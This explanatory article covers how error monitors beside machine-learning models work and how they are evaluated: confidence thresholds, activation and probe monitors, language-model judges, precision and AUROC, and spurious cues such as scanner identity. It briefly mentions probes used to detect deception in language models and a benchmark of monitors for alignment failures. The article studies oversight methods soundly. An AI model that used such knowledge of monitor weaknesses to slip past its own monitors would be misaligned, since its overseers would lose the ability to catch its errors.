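# Checking whether an error monitor's rejections rest on real features of the input

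## What a monitoring model is and what its rejections report

A monitoring model, or monitor, is a second model or scoring rule that runs beside a machine-learning system, called the base model, and decides which of its outputs to accept. The base model may be a classifier that reads medical scans, a network that steers a robot or a language model that answers questions. When the monitor rates an output as too risky, it rejects the case, and a fallback takes over, such as a radiologist, a slower model or an emergency brake. Engineers add monitors because most base models answer every input and often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

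A rejection withholds an output rather than correcting it. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, describe it as turning a wrong output, which the surrounding system cannot foresee, into a missing output, which it can prepare for. Developers usually judge a monitor by how many errors it catches on test data. That count doesn't show which property of the scans, actions or answers triggered the rejections, and a monitor can catch many errors through a property that has little to do with them.

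### Score, threshold and rejection

Write f(x) for the base model's output on an input x, and y for the correct answer. The base model makes an error when f(x) differs from y. (Where the output is a number, such as a steering angle, it will nearly always be slightly off, so someone first has to decide how large a deviation counts.) The monitor computes a number s(x), the score, with higher values meaning that an error is likelier, and compares it with a fixed number t, the threshold:

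reject x when s(x) ≥ t, and accept it otherwise.

Lowering the threshold t catches more errors but also stops more correct outputs. A rejection means only that the score reached t. Any further conclusion, such as that the scan is blurred or the answer is made up, is an inference about what produced the score.

The notation s(x) does not show whether the score uses anything besides the input. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish monitors that receive only the input from monitors that also use the base model's output or other properties. An input-only monitor can run first, so the base model doesn't have to run on inputs the monitor rejects. However, it has no direct information about what the base model did with the input.

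### The main kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a threshold on the base model's own confidence. A classifier usually ends in a step called softmax, which turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each class. If the largest of these is p, the monitor's score is 1 − p. The idea of a "reject option" goes back to Chow, who gave the optimum rejection rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting is better once 1 − p exceeds c, which makes c the threshold. With two classes and c = 0.2, an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rule answers only when one class has a probability above 0.8. The rule assumes that the probabilities are right, but networks tend to be overconfident.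 In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier that got 92.4% of a set of images right, while its top probability on them averaged 0.981. A different threshold makes up for much of this overconfidence as long as errors still tend to receive lower probabilities than correct answers.

An older line of work checks whether a network's internal state resembles anything from training. Many networks consist of units, or neurons, that output either zero or a positive number, so recording which neurons in a late layer are positive gives each image a pattern of ones and zeros. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) stores the patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly, grouped by class. In operation, it counts the positions at which a new pattern differs from the nearest stored one for the predicted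 class, and warns when the count exceeds a set tolerance. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network got 1.19% of the validation images wrong. When an exact match was required, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and about one in ten of those was an error. With a tolerance of two positions, it flagged only 0.6%, and nearly one in three was an error. The higher tolerance also reduced the share of all errors that were flagged, from more than two thirds to about a sixth.

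*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) replaced the on-off patterns with ranges. For each group of similar training images, the monitor stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and these ranges form a box. It rejects an input whose values fit none of the boxes for the predicted class. Its purpose is to catch inputs from classes the network had never learned, rather than errors on familiar classes.

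A trained error predictor learns from examples of the base model's successes and failures, and its inputs vary widely between methods. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) gives a set of decision trees the classifier's full list of class probabilities. Khokhar and colleagues train a second classifier to make one prediction from up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure, such as the disagreement between the base model and several checking classifiers. A base model gets nearly all of its training data right, so a predictor trained on those cases has few errors to learn from and becomes too optimistic. *PRISM* (2026) therefore takes its examples only from predictions on data that the base model had not trained on, whereas *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* uses the base model's training set.

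Probes are small classifiers, often just a weighted sum, that developers train on the base model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes an input. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, cite a case in which researchers trained a classifier on one hidden layer to identify unreliable predictions. They found no settled guidance on which layer to read, and results that varied across datasets. Activations can hold information that never reaches the output, which is why researchers use probes to look for deception in language models. But activations also encode a text's topic, length and format, and a probe could rely on any of these instead.

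Finally, a language model can serve as a judge. It reads the base model's answer, or the whole record of an agent (a language model that works through a task by calling software tools), and returns a verdict or a number. Judges are easy to set up because they need no labelled errors, but without training they may do no better than chance. *StopLoss* (2026) tested how well language models predict, five tool calls into a run, that an agent will fail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, an ensemble of untuned models scored 0.494 and 0.450 in two settings. Training raised the scores to 0.642 and 0.645. A judge can also print a reason for its verdict, but that reason is more text from the same model and may not match what determined the score.

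### A trained error predictor step by step

In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) built a very simple error predictor. They first trained a base model, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They kept its accuracy low, at about 64%, so that there would be many errors to predict.

Next they ran the base model on held-out images and gave each image a new label z. It is 1 if the base model got the image right and 0 if it got it wrong; whether the picture shows a cat or a truck no longer matters. A second, separate network then trained on pairs of image and new label. It outputs a probability p that the base model will be right, and training pushes down the usual loss for yes-or-no questions,

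−[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)],

which grows large when the network puts a high probability on the wrong answer. The second network never receives the base model's prediction, its confidence or its activations. It gets the picture and nothing else. In the notation above, s(x) = 1 − p.

To test the monitor, Totakura and Chakraborty sorted the 10,000 test images by its score, kept a fixed share with the lowest scores and measured the base model's accuracy on them. When they kept 60% of the images, the base model was right 99.99% of the time, compared with 99.30% when they sorted by plain softmax confidence. That is less than one error in 6,000 images, compared with about 42. Softmax confidence did marginally better when they kept 40% of the images or fewer, so the monitor's advantage in this table is real but narrow.

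The absolute accuracy is more striking than the gap. The base model gets 64.08% of all test images right, so when 70% of the images are kept, accuracy on them can be at most 64.08/70, or about 91.5%, however the images are ordered. MetaErr reaches 91.51%. On these figures, a network that receives only the picture has ranked almost every image the base model gets right ahead of almost every image it gets wrong. The table calls for some caution, because its values for a blend of the two scores exceed this maximum, which is arithmetically impossible.

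If the ordering is anywhere near that good, it would be useful to know which features of the images reveal the errors. Totakura and Chakraborty do not investigate this, writing that their method is about predicting errors accurately "rather than the interpretability aspect of what caused the error". They do show a few rejected images from a different dataset, made up of house numbers, in which the digits are mirrored or several digits crowd the frame. Those would be sensible grounds for rejection, but the two researchers picked the images, all of them are cases where the monitor was right, and nobody counted how many mirrored digits it accepted.

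### Counting rejections

An invented example illustrates the usual measures of a monitor. A classifier labels 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. A monitor rejects 120 of the scans, 31 of which the classifier got wrong.

| | Base model wrong | Base model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 31 | 89 | 120 |
| Accepted | 69 | 811 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of rejected outputs that are errors, which is 31 of 120, or 25.8%. Recall is the share of errors that the monitor rejects, which is 31 of 100, or 31%; the other 69 are missed errors. The false positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejects, which is 89 of 900, or 9.9%.

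Whether 25.8% is a good precision depends on how common errors are. The base model gets a tenth of all scans wrong, so rejecting 120 scans at random would catch 12 errors on average. Lift is the monitor's precision divided by this base rate, 25.8% over 10%, or 2.6. Precision would be lower if errors were rarer and the monitor's recall and false positive rate stayed the same. If the base model got only 10 scans in 1,000 wrong, for example, the monitor would catch about 3 errors and reject about 98 correct outputs, for a precision of roughly 3%.

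Ferreira and colleagues warn that plain accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare, as they are here. The monitor is right on 842 of the 1,000 scans (31 rejected errors plus 811 accepted correct outputs), but a monitor that never rejected anything would be right on 900.

These figures are all for one threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the score across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct case. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of an error and a correct case, and if the error had the higher score in 63,000 of them, the AUROC would be 0.70. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means that every error scores higher than every correct case.

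Gogulapati's classifier misclassified 708 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Rejecting the 1,000 images with the lowest softmax confidence caught 425 of those errors, for a precision of 42.5%, a recall of 60% and a lift of 6. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.923. A score based on how far an image's internal representation lay from the average for its predicted class had an AUROC of 0.822, and adding that distance to the confidence scores lowered their AUROC to 0.881. These results come from a single training run, but these measures are good at detecting gaps of that size.

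Precision, recall, false positive rate, lift and AUROC cannot show what a rejection is based on, because none of them is calculated from the scan itself. The first four use only whether the monitor rejected each case and whether the base model was wrong. AUROC uses the monitor's score instead of its verdict. Two monitors that reject the same 120 scans therefore get the same results on the first four metrics, even if one responds to blur over the lungs and the other to the scanner that took the image.

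A crude rule can score fairly well. Gogulapati's classifier did worst on cats, recognising 83.7% of the 1,000 in the test set and getting 163 wrong. A monitor that rejected every picture of a cat would have a precision of 16.3% and a lift of 2.3, not far below the invented monitor's 2.6, with no information about which cats the classifier got wrong. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) includes a rule of the same type in its tests of failure prediction for coding agents. The rule scores each run by the usual failure rate of the model that produced it, without looking at the run itself.

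When preparing their data, Khokhar and colleagues guarded against a related problem by deleting timestamps, identifiers and experiment numbers from every table, on the grounds that classifiers given such columns "may learn how experiments were made instead of how the system behaves". Such information is easy to delete from a table, where it has its own named column, but harder to remove from a photograph or a hidden layer, where it isn't labelled.

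## When the basis of a rejection counts as meaningful

The basis of a rejection is whatever pushed the monitor's score over the threshold, for instance blur over the lungs or the grain typical of one scanner. Any property of the input, the output or the base model's internal state that changes the score is a cue. A cue gives a rejection a meaningful basis if it meets three conditions:

- It is predictive: the base model makes more errors on cases that have the cue than on cases that lack it.
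- It is stable: the link with errors survives when incidental features of the data change, such as the hospital, the camera or the layout of a prompt.
- It is case-specific: among otherwise similar cases, it separates the base model's errors from its correct outputs, instead of only marking a group in which errors are common.

A spurious signal is a cue whose link with errors comes only from how someone collected or labelled the data, so the link may not hold in use. Precision, recall, lift and AUROC, computed on one pooled test set, measure only whether a monitor's cues predict errors.

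### The scan example, split by scanner

The invented monitor from the previous section rejects 120 of 1,000 scans and has a lift of 2.6. Suppose 200 of the scans came from a portable scanner and the other 800 from fixed ones.

| | Scans | Errors | Error rate | Rejected | Errors among rejected | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 200 | 60 | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.0 |
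| Fixed | 800 | 40 | 5% | 20 | 1 | 5% | 1.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 120 | 31 | 25.8% | 2.6 |

Within each group, the monitor does no better than chance. Randomly rejecting half of the portable scans and one in forty of the others would give the same results on average. The whole lift of 2.6 comes from recognising the scanner. Rejecting every portable scan would give higher precision (30%) and recall (60%) than the monitor, although it would stop 200 scans instead of 120.

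The monitor's cue is therefore predictive but not case-specific. Whether it is stable depends on why the classifier does badly on portable scans, which the table doesn't show. Whatever the reason, the link between portable scans and errors may not last. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark built on cancer patients' CT scans, points out that hospitals update or replace scanners and their settings. Suppose an update reduces the error rate on portable scans to 5%. The monitor still rejects 100 of them, but now only about 5 are errors. Adding the 20 rejected scans from the fixed machines gives 6 errors in 120 rejections, or 5%, which is also the new error rate for all scans. The lift has dropped to 1.0, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

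Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found something similar in a real classifier, a network they trained to detect hip fractures in X-rays (*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*). It was a base model, not a monitor, but the same test applies. Its AUROC, here the chance that an X-ray with a fracture scores higher than one without, was 0.78. They then built test sets in which the patients without fractures resembled those with fractures. Matching age and sex made little difference (0.76), but matching everything known about the patients, such as recent falls, reduced the AUROC to 0.67. When they also matched hospital variables, including the scanner and whether a doctor had marked the order as urgent, it fell to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The same kind of network could identify the scanner model from the X-ray almost perfectly.

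Matching doesn't always have this effect. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's fracture detector, which scored 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer variables to match there, so the result is less conclusive than it looks, but it shows that a detector can pass the test.

### Cues that meet only some of the conditions

The previous section's rule of rejecting every picture of a cat is predictive, and it would probably stay so on new photographs as long as nobody retrained the classifier. But it isn't case-specific, because it treats all cat pictures alike.

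A cue can also be case-specific without being stable. Suppose radiographers put a small marker on any scan during which the patient moved. The marker would pick out likely errors even among scans from the same machine, but a monitor that relied on it would stop working if the hospital dropped the practice. Other cues seem sensible to a radiologist but don't predict errors. For example, rejecting tilted scans is pointless if the classifier handles them well.

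With language models, each group is often the set of answers to one question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten answers to an easy question, nine of them right, and ten answers to a hard question, one of them right. A certainty score is 1 for every answer to the easy question and 0 for every answer to the hard one. Its AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within either question, because all ten answers have the same score. A monitor that detected only the topic of a question could get a high AUROC in the same way.

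Zhou and colleagues then tested five language models on competition mathematics and science questions, using four measures of certainty calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to the next piece of text. For every combination of model and measure, certainty was better at identifying questions the model usually gets right than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to guessing at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes testing this ability directly by taking pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence.

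### Errors, unfamiliar inputs and hard inputs

Much of the research on monitors tests whether they detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs rather than errors. OOD inputs are unlike the base model's training data. Other monitors respond mainly to inputs whose right answer is hard to determine. Hendrickx and colleagues call these two grounds for rejection novelty and ambiguity. Ambiguity can arise because two classes overlap or because the model is too simple for the task, and more training data won't necessarily help with either. Neither novelty nor ambiguity guarantees an error, and a base model can also be wrong on familiar, clear inputs.

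Confidence scores often fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from hard ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many of these photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a lamp on it, and the networks were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. Confidence scores separated these multi-object photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones were also accepted on average. The scores were therefore poor at OOD detection, but they could still be good at detecting errors, which the study did not measure.

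In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods that detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images well also catch errors well. They paired each of three standard image datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained images with small changes designed to fool the network. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios.

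They began by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. On sets with new classes, where the network's answer is always wrong, the detector's median recall for errors was still below 0.93, because it accepted every error on a familiar image. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks. Precision also fell on those images, because the network classified many of them correctly.

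Such figures depend heavily on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose a network misclassifies 700 of 10,000 familiar images, or 7%. If it also receives 10,000 images from new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or 93%. If it receives only 1,000, the detector catches 1,000 of 1,700, or 59%. Most systems probably receive a smaller share of unfamiliar inputs than these test sets contain, so even a perfect OOD detector could miss a much larger share of their errors.

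Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real monitors by how well they detected OOD images and by how well they detected errors, and the two rankings differed. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, which rejects inputs whose neuron values fall outside stored ranges, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. A developer who wanted to catch as many errors as possible, but chose by OOD recall, could therefore have picked the wrong monitor. Every monitor that needed a threshold got the one that worked best on the test data, so the comparison leaves out the difficulty of choosing a threshold in practice.

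Other studies mostly agree. Ferreira and colleagues, whose survey shares several authors with this study, recommend judging monitors by the incorrect predictions they detect, while still testing them on each kind of unfamiliar input the system may meet. A separate team, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that no published method beat plain softmax confidence across a realistic range of conditions. Methods from OOD research did best only on images from a completely different context, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found softmax confidence hard to beat on medical images, and concluded that OOD results are not a reliable guide to how well a score detects misclassifications. Some benchmarks have since included errors in their definition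 of OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, counts a dataset from a different context as OOD only if the difference is large enough to make unreliable classification likely.

Neither approach is better in every case. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested two monitors on a network that locates the runway in landing images. An OOD monitor rejected images with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges. A box monitor checked the network's activations for signs of an error. The network got 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images wrong. Each monitor correctly rejected about 4% of all images, but the OOD monitor wrongly rejected another 15.0%, and the box monitor another 6.6%. Those figures imply a lift of about 1.1 for the OOD monitor, barely better than chance, and 1.9 for the box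 monitor.

When Dario and colleagues corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise or added brightness, the OOD monitor caught far more errors. With the mildest level of random noise it caught all of them, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. Across all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, its lift within each set stayed between about 0.8 and 1.05. As with the portable scanner, the monitor detected the corrupted images as a group, and the network failed more often on that group, but the monitor couldn't distinguish the corrupted images the network would get wrong from those it would get right. Under random noise, the box monitor's rejections were right less often than random rejections would have been. Dario and colleagues recommend using the OOD monitor to remove clearly abnormal images and the box monitor to judge the rest.

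### Four difficult cases

A snowy background is a meaningful basis for rejection if the base model fails in snow, even though snow looks irrelevant to whether a pedestrian is crossing the road. A monitor has to predict the base model's errors, which needn't match what a person finds difficult. Ferreira and colleagues list snow among the conditions that training data may not cover, and a detector trained on summer images could well fail in it.

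The snow example also shows that the case-specific condition depends on how the cases are grouped. Among images from the same camera, those with snow would contain more errors, so snow meets the condition. Grouping images by any real cause of errors would hide its effect, as would happen if one compared snowy images only with other snowy images. The groups should therefore be based on incidental features, such as the camera or the date, and not on the suspected cause. If noise in the portable scans caused the classifier's errors, the amount of noise in a scan could be a meaningful basis even though the identity of the scanner is not. Stability applies only to a particular base model, so retraining the detector on winter images could remove the link between snow and errors.

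A second difficulty is that the base model handles some unfamiliar inputs correctly. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the CIFAR-10 test images, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. The error rate roughly tripled, so brightness was predictive, but a monitor that rejected all the brightened images would have falsely rejected about four out of five, however odd they looked. Those rejections could still have a meaningful basis, since any imperfect cue leads to some false rejections. Khokhar and colleagues accept that unknown inputs do not always cause errors, but consider it sensible at times to reject them anyway. That can be a reasonable precaution under untested conditions, but it doesn't amount to detecting errors.

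Sometimes the supposed error is a labelling mistake. If a classifier finds a real fracture that the labeller overlooked, its answer counts as wrong in the test, and a monitor scores better for rejecting it. Here, an error means an output that is actually wrong, so rejecting the correct fracture finding is a false rejection. A similar problem affects photographs that show several objects but have only one recorded label. Occasional random labelling mistakes mostly make a monitor's results less precise. Systematic ones are more harmful because a monitor trained on them learns the labeller's habits. If a grader tends to mark long answers wrong, for example, length will appear to predict errors.

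A rejection can be correct for an unrelated reason. The scan monitor caught 31 errors, 30 of them on scans from the portable scanner. Each of those 30 rejections was correct and may have prevented a wrong diagnosis. But if the same 30 scans had come from a fixed machine, and the monitor responded only to the scanner, it would probably have rejected at most one of them. Counting correct rejections therefore can't show whether they had a meaningful basis. Whether they did depends on what the monitor would have done if the incidental features had been different.

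### From the test set to use

Developers often reason that a monitor predicts errors on the test set, so it will predict them in use. The argument needs four premises:

1. On the test set, the monitor gives higher scores to the cases labelled as errors.
2. Those labels are right.
3. The base model and the monitor stay the same after the test.
4. Cases with a given cue are wrong about as often in use as they were in the test.

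A high AUROC shows only that the scores are linked to the labels. Developers can check the labels by having experts review a sample, and they can keep both models fixed. Even then, a spurious signal can stop predicting errors when conditions change. In the scan example, the error rate on portable scans fell from 30% during the test to 5% after the update, so a portable scan no longer indicated the same risk of error. Testing on a random subset of the original data can't reveal this problem, because the subset contains the same scanners in roughly the same proportions.

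Jaeger and colleagues found that, outside OOD research, developers almost always test confidence scores on data from the same source as the training data. Their own results show that this can mislead. On one set of biomedical images, they compared softmax confidence with DeepGamblers, a method that trains a classifier together with its own rejection score. The error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.4% with DeepGamblers and 1.0% with softmax confidence. On a shifted version of the data, DeepGamblers did worse, with 21.8% against 14.3%. DeepGamblers also changes the classifier, so the rejection score may not be the cause. A hospital that relied on the ordinary test would still have chosen the combination of classifier and score that let through more errors after the shift.

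### Whether the basis matters if the monitor works

A pragmatist could object that the basis of a rejection doesn't matter as long as it keeps predicting errors in use. A monitor should stop errors without requiring too much review, and stopping an error is equally useful whatever triggered the rejection. If the classifier keeps getting 30% of portable scans wrong, a hospital has good reason to send all portable scans to a radiologist. It would catch 60% of the errors by checking 20% of all scans, and everyone could understand the rule.

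Zhou and colleagues provide evidence that information about a group can be useful. They used a model's certainty early in its answers, which mainly reflects how hard the question is, to decide how many answers to generate. They then used its certainty near the end of each answer to weight that answer's vote. Compared with always generating 256 answers and taking a majority vote, this reduced generated text by 82.4%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 78.71% to 79.54%. The reduction came from the early signal about the question, so a method restricted to case-specific cues would have lost it.

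Unfamiliarity may also be the only warning of a failure nobody has foreseen. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests this by training monitors for language models on data with no examples of the failures they are tested on.

The pragmatist is right wherever the link holds, but a test score can't show that it will. To rely on the portable-scanner rule, the hospital needs either to know why those scans cause errors, which means investigating the basis after all, or to keep checking a sample of outputs against the correct diagnosis. Regular checks can work even if the hospital doesn't know the cause, but they reveal that the link has failed only afterward, when the monitor may already have accepted many errors.

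Group information also doesn't help choose among cases within the group. If the radiologist has time for only 50 of the 200 portable scans, the monitor's rejections are no better than a random selection. And average accuracy can rise while accuracy for the worst-served group falls. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that this can happen when a classifier declines to answer its least confident cases, and that spurious correlations in the data made it especially likely.

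A hidden basis also causes trouble when someone combines the monitor's output with other information. If a rejection was based on the scanner, a radiologist who knows that the scan came from the portable machine and treats the rejection as separate evidence counts the scanner twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake by combining their fracture detector's prediction with patient and hospital data as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on everything together and 0.87 for the patient and hospital data alone. Double counting therefore reduced performance only slightly, and the detector's prediction was still useful. But the simulation used data from the same hospital system, where the links between scanners, patients and fractures still held.

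## Reading the rejected samples and the ones let through

The simplest way to look for the basis of a monitor's rejections is to read some of the rejected samples. This requires no access to the monitor's internals and can reveal cues that nobody thought to test. But people find patterns in almost any set of examples, so a review needs safeguards.

### The review procedure

1. Sort the test cases into four cells: correct rejections, false rejections, missed errors and correct acceptances. Draw a random sample from each.
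2. Shuffle the samples together. Hide the monitor's verdict and score from the reviewer, along with whether the base model was right.
3. Ask the reviewer to write down properties that several cases share, such as visible grain or a tilted patient, and to mark every case that has them.
4. Reveal the cells and count how often each property occurs in each one.
5. Turn the most promising difference into a short description, such as "rejects scans from the portable scanner", and test it on fresh cases.

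For the invented scan monitor, a count over all 1,000 scans gives these figures:

| Cell | Scans | From the portable scanner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rejections | 31 | 30 | 97% |
| False rejections | 89 | 70 | 79% |
| Missed errors | 69 | 30 | 43% |
| Correct acceptances | 811 | 70 | 9% |

The most useful comparison is between false rejections and correct acceptances. The classifier got all 900 of these scans right, so errors the monitor caught can't explain the gap between 79% and 9%. Comparing all rejections with all acceptances is less informative because, if a monitor catches errors, any property that accompanies errors will be more common among its rejections, even if the monitor responds to something else.

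To judge whether a property that is common among rejections matters, the reviewer needs to know how common it is overall. The portable scanner produced 83% of the rejected scans, which is notable only because it produced 20% of all scans. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about driving images, where a description written without a second set for comparison tends to be trivial ("there are cars") or endless.

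Figures from *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, show how much it matters to compare rejection rates with and without a pattern. *UNMASK* lists surface patterns in responses marked as chosen or rejected. In one category, 82% of responses longer than 300 words were rejected, and in another, 82% of responses containing digits were. The odds ratio, which is the odds of rejection with the pattern divided by the odds without it, was 6.39 for length but only 2.38 for digits. This implies that about 42% of the shorter responses were rejected, compared with about 66% of the responses without digits. Length therefore made a much bigger difference than digits, even though the rejection rate was 82% for responses with either pattern.

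If the reviewer draws the same number of cases from every cell, the counts need to be weighted by cell size before they are combined. A simple average of the two accepted cells gives a portable share of 26%, but the true share is 11% (100 of 880) because correct acceptances far outnumber missed errors.

### How many samples, and which ones

Suppose a reviewer reads 60 randomly chosen rejections by a prompt filter and finds no case of a suspected trigger word. If a share p of all rejections contains the word, the chance of drawing 60 without it is

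(1 − p)⁶⁰.

For p = 5%, this probability is 4.6%. The true share is probably below about 5%, since a larger share would rarely produce such a sample. A common shortcut for this limit is 3 divided by the number of cases, which gives 10% for 30 cases and 1% for 300. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises the cue in every case that has it, which is much more reasonable for a trigger word than for a faint texture in a scan.

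Reading the rejected samples also assumes that they were chosen at random. Developers often read the highest-scoring rejections instead, because these seem to show most clearly what the monitor responds to. But a monitor can respond to several cues, and the strongest may not cause most of the rejections. For example, it might give its highest scores to ten severely blurred scans and reject another hundred, with scores just over the threshold, because of the scanner used. Someone who read only the top ten would conclude that the monitor detects blur and miss the effect of the scanner.

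Research on the internal features of language models has found a similar problem. (The section "Describing a monitor through concepts a person can name" covers how researchers name such features.) *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared descriptions based on the examples that activated a feature most strongly with those based on a wider range. Descriptions based on the top examples were more specific but missed more of the cases that also activated the feature. Testing only on other top examples would have hidden this, so the test used ten examples from each tenth of the activation range. Reviewers can similarly divide a monitor's rejections into bands by score and sample from each. This sampling won't correct for an unrepresentative dataset, however. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that bias in a dataset can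 make explanations misleading even when the examples are real.

### Hiding the verdict

Reviewers who know that a monitor flagged a case may look for a reason to agree. Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya (2023) planned for this when they built an inspection system at CERN, described in *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface*. The system looks for scratches and dust on silicon sensors for CMS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. It flags sensor defects rather than another model's errors, but people have to review its flags in much the same way.

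The system uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on images of normal surfaces, so it rebuilds defects poorly. A classifier then examines the difference between the original and the rebuilt image in small square patches. If any patch looks defective, the system flags the whole image. Inspectors check the flagged images, accepting or rejecting the suggested patches and adding any that the system missed.

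Grönroos and colleagues also showed the inspectors 10% of the images that the system classified as normal. They expected inspectors who saw only flagged images to tend to approve everything and trust the system. They did not measure whether the mixing prevented this. Mixing in normal images is weaker than hiding the verdict, since the inspectors still judged the system's suggestions.

To measure performance, the team labelled all 5,030 images from 15 sensor scans. The system caught 97.5% of the defective images and missed 12, and 61.8% of the images it flagged were defective. Showing inspectors a random tenth of the unflagged images would have revealed about one of those 12 on average. Mixing in normal images may keep inspectors alert, but finding rare missed errors takes a much larger sample.

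Ten of the missed images had light scratches or small dust particles, and two had defects of a new type. The system missed some defects because they lay on or near the border between two patches, so Grönroos and colleagues proposed a second, shifted grid. The false alarms clustered around cell borders, printed cell numbers, contact marks and the guard ring, a protective structure at the sensor's edge. The autoencoder also rebuilds several of these normal areas poorly, so the system seems to respond to anything that is hard to rebuild, whether or not it is damage.

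Reviewers should also check the labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) manually reviews some of the mistakes made by its filter for unsafe prompts. Many of the prompts that the filter flagged but the benchmark labelled safe were arguably unsafe, so *GLiGuard* concludes that the filter's true false positive rate is lower than the benchmark scores suggest. That is plausible, but the review covered only cases where the filter and the labels disagreed. Some labels may also be wrong where the two agree, and correcting those would make the filter look worse. Estimating the true rate requires a sample from all four combinations of label and filter decision, checked by someone who doesn't know what the filter decided.

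### Testing the description on fresh cases

A reviewer who compares dozens of properties will probably find some that differ by chance between rejected and accepted cases. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested a procedure for filtering out these chance differences. They studied which properties of a question accompany a language model's errors, but a reviewer can use the same method for a monitor's rejections.

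They start with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties and split the cases into two halves. On one half, they compare the error rates of cases with and without each property. They also shuffle each property's labels among the cases, which breaks any real link with errors, to see how large a gap chance alone can produce. If a property's real gap is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones, they check that property on the other half and report it only if the gap there has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

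One test used 160 questions that required finding a project's code in a set of linked tables. The model got 65% wrong when this took three lookups, but only 7.5% when it took one. This pattern passed the check. In a test on LongBench v2, a public benchmark of questions about long documents, one property had a gap of 36 points on the first half of the cases but only 5 on the second, so a reviewer who stopped after the first half would have reported a strong pattern.

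Repantis and colleagues also ran the check on shuffled data with no real patterns and 41 candidate properties, and it reported at least one false pattern in 8.5% of runs. The rate was 1.4% for a standard correction for multiple comparisons followed by the same check on the second half. The check also missed most moderate effects. With 115 to 160 cases, it confirmed a real gap of 15 points in fewer than one simulated run in ten and needed a gap of at least 36 points to succeed about 80% of the time. A failed check on a small sample is therefore weak evidence against a description. The scan monitor would be an easy case because it rejects 50% of portable scans and 2.5% of the others, a gap of 47.5 points.

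### Monitors made of readable rules

Developers can measure a fixed list of properties and have an algorithm group the cases, instead of relying on a reviewer's notes. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor this way for a network that detects objects in camera images from cars. They described each image by eight conditions: weather, type of scene, time of day, brightness, clearness, contrast, and whether the image was blurry or had low contrast. They also recorded whether the detector had missed an object.

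The algorithm forms groups of similar conditions, each with a typical example at its centre. The groups are fuzzy, meaning that an image belongs to each of them to some degree between 0 and 1. If o lists the conditions of an image, p those of the typical example, and σ² measures how spread out the group is, the degree of membership is

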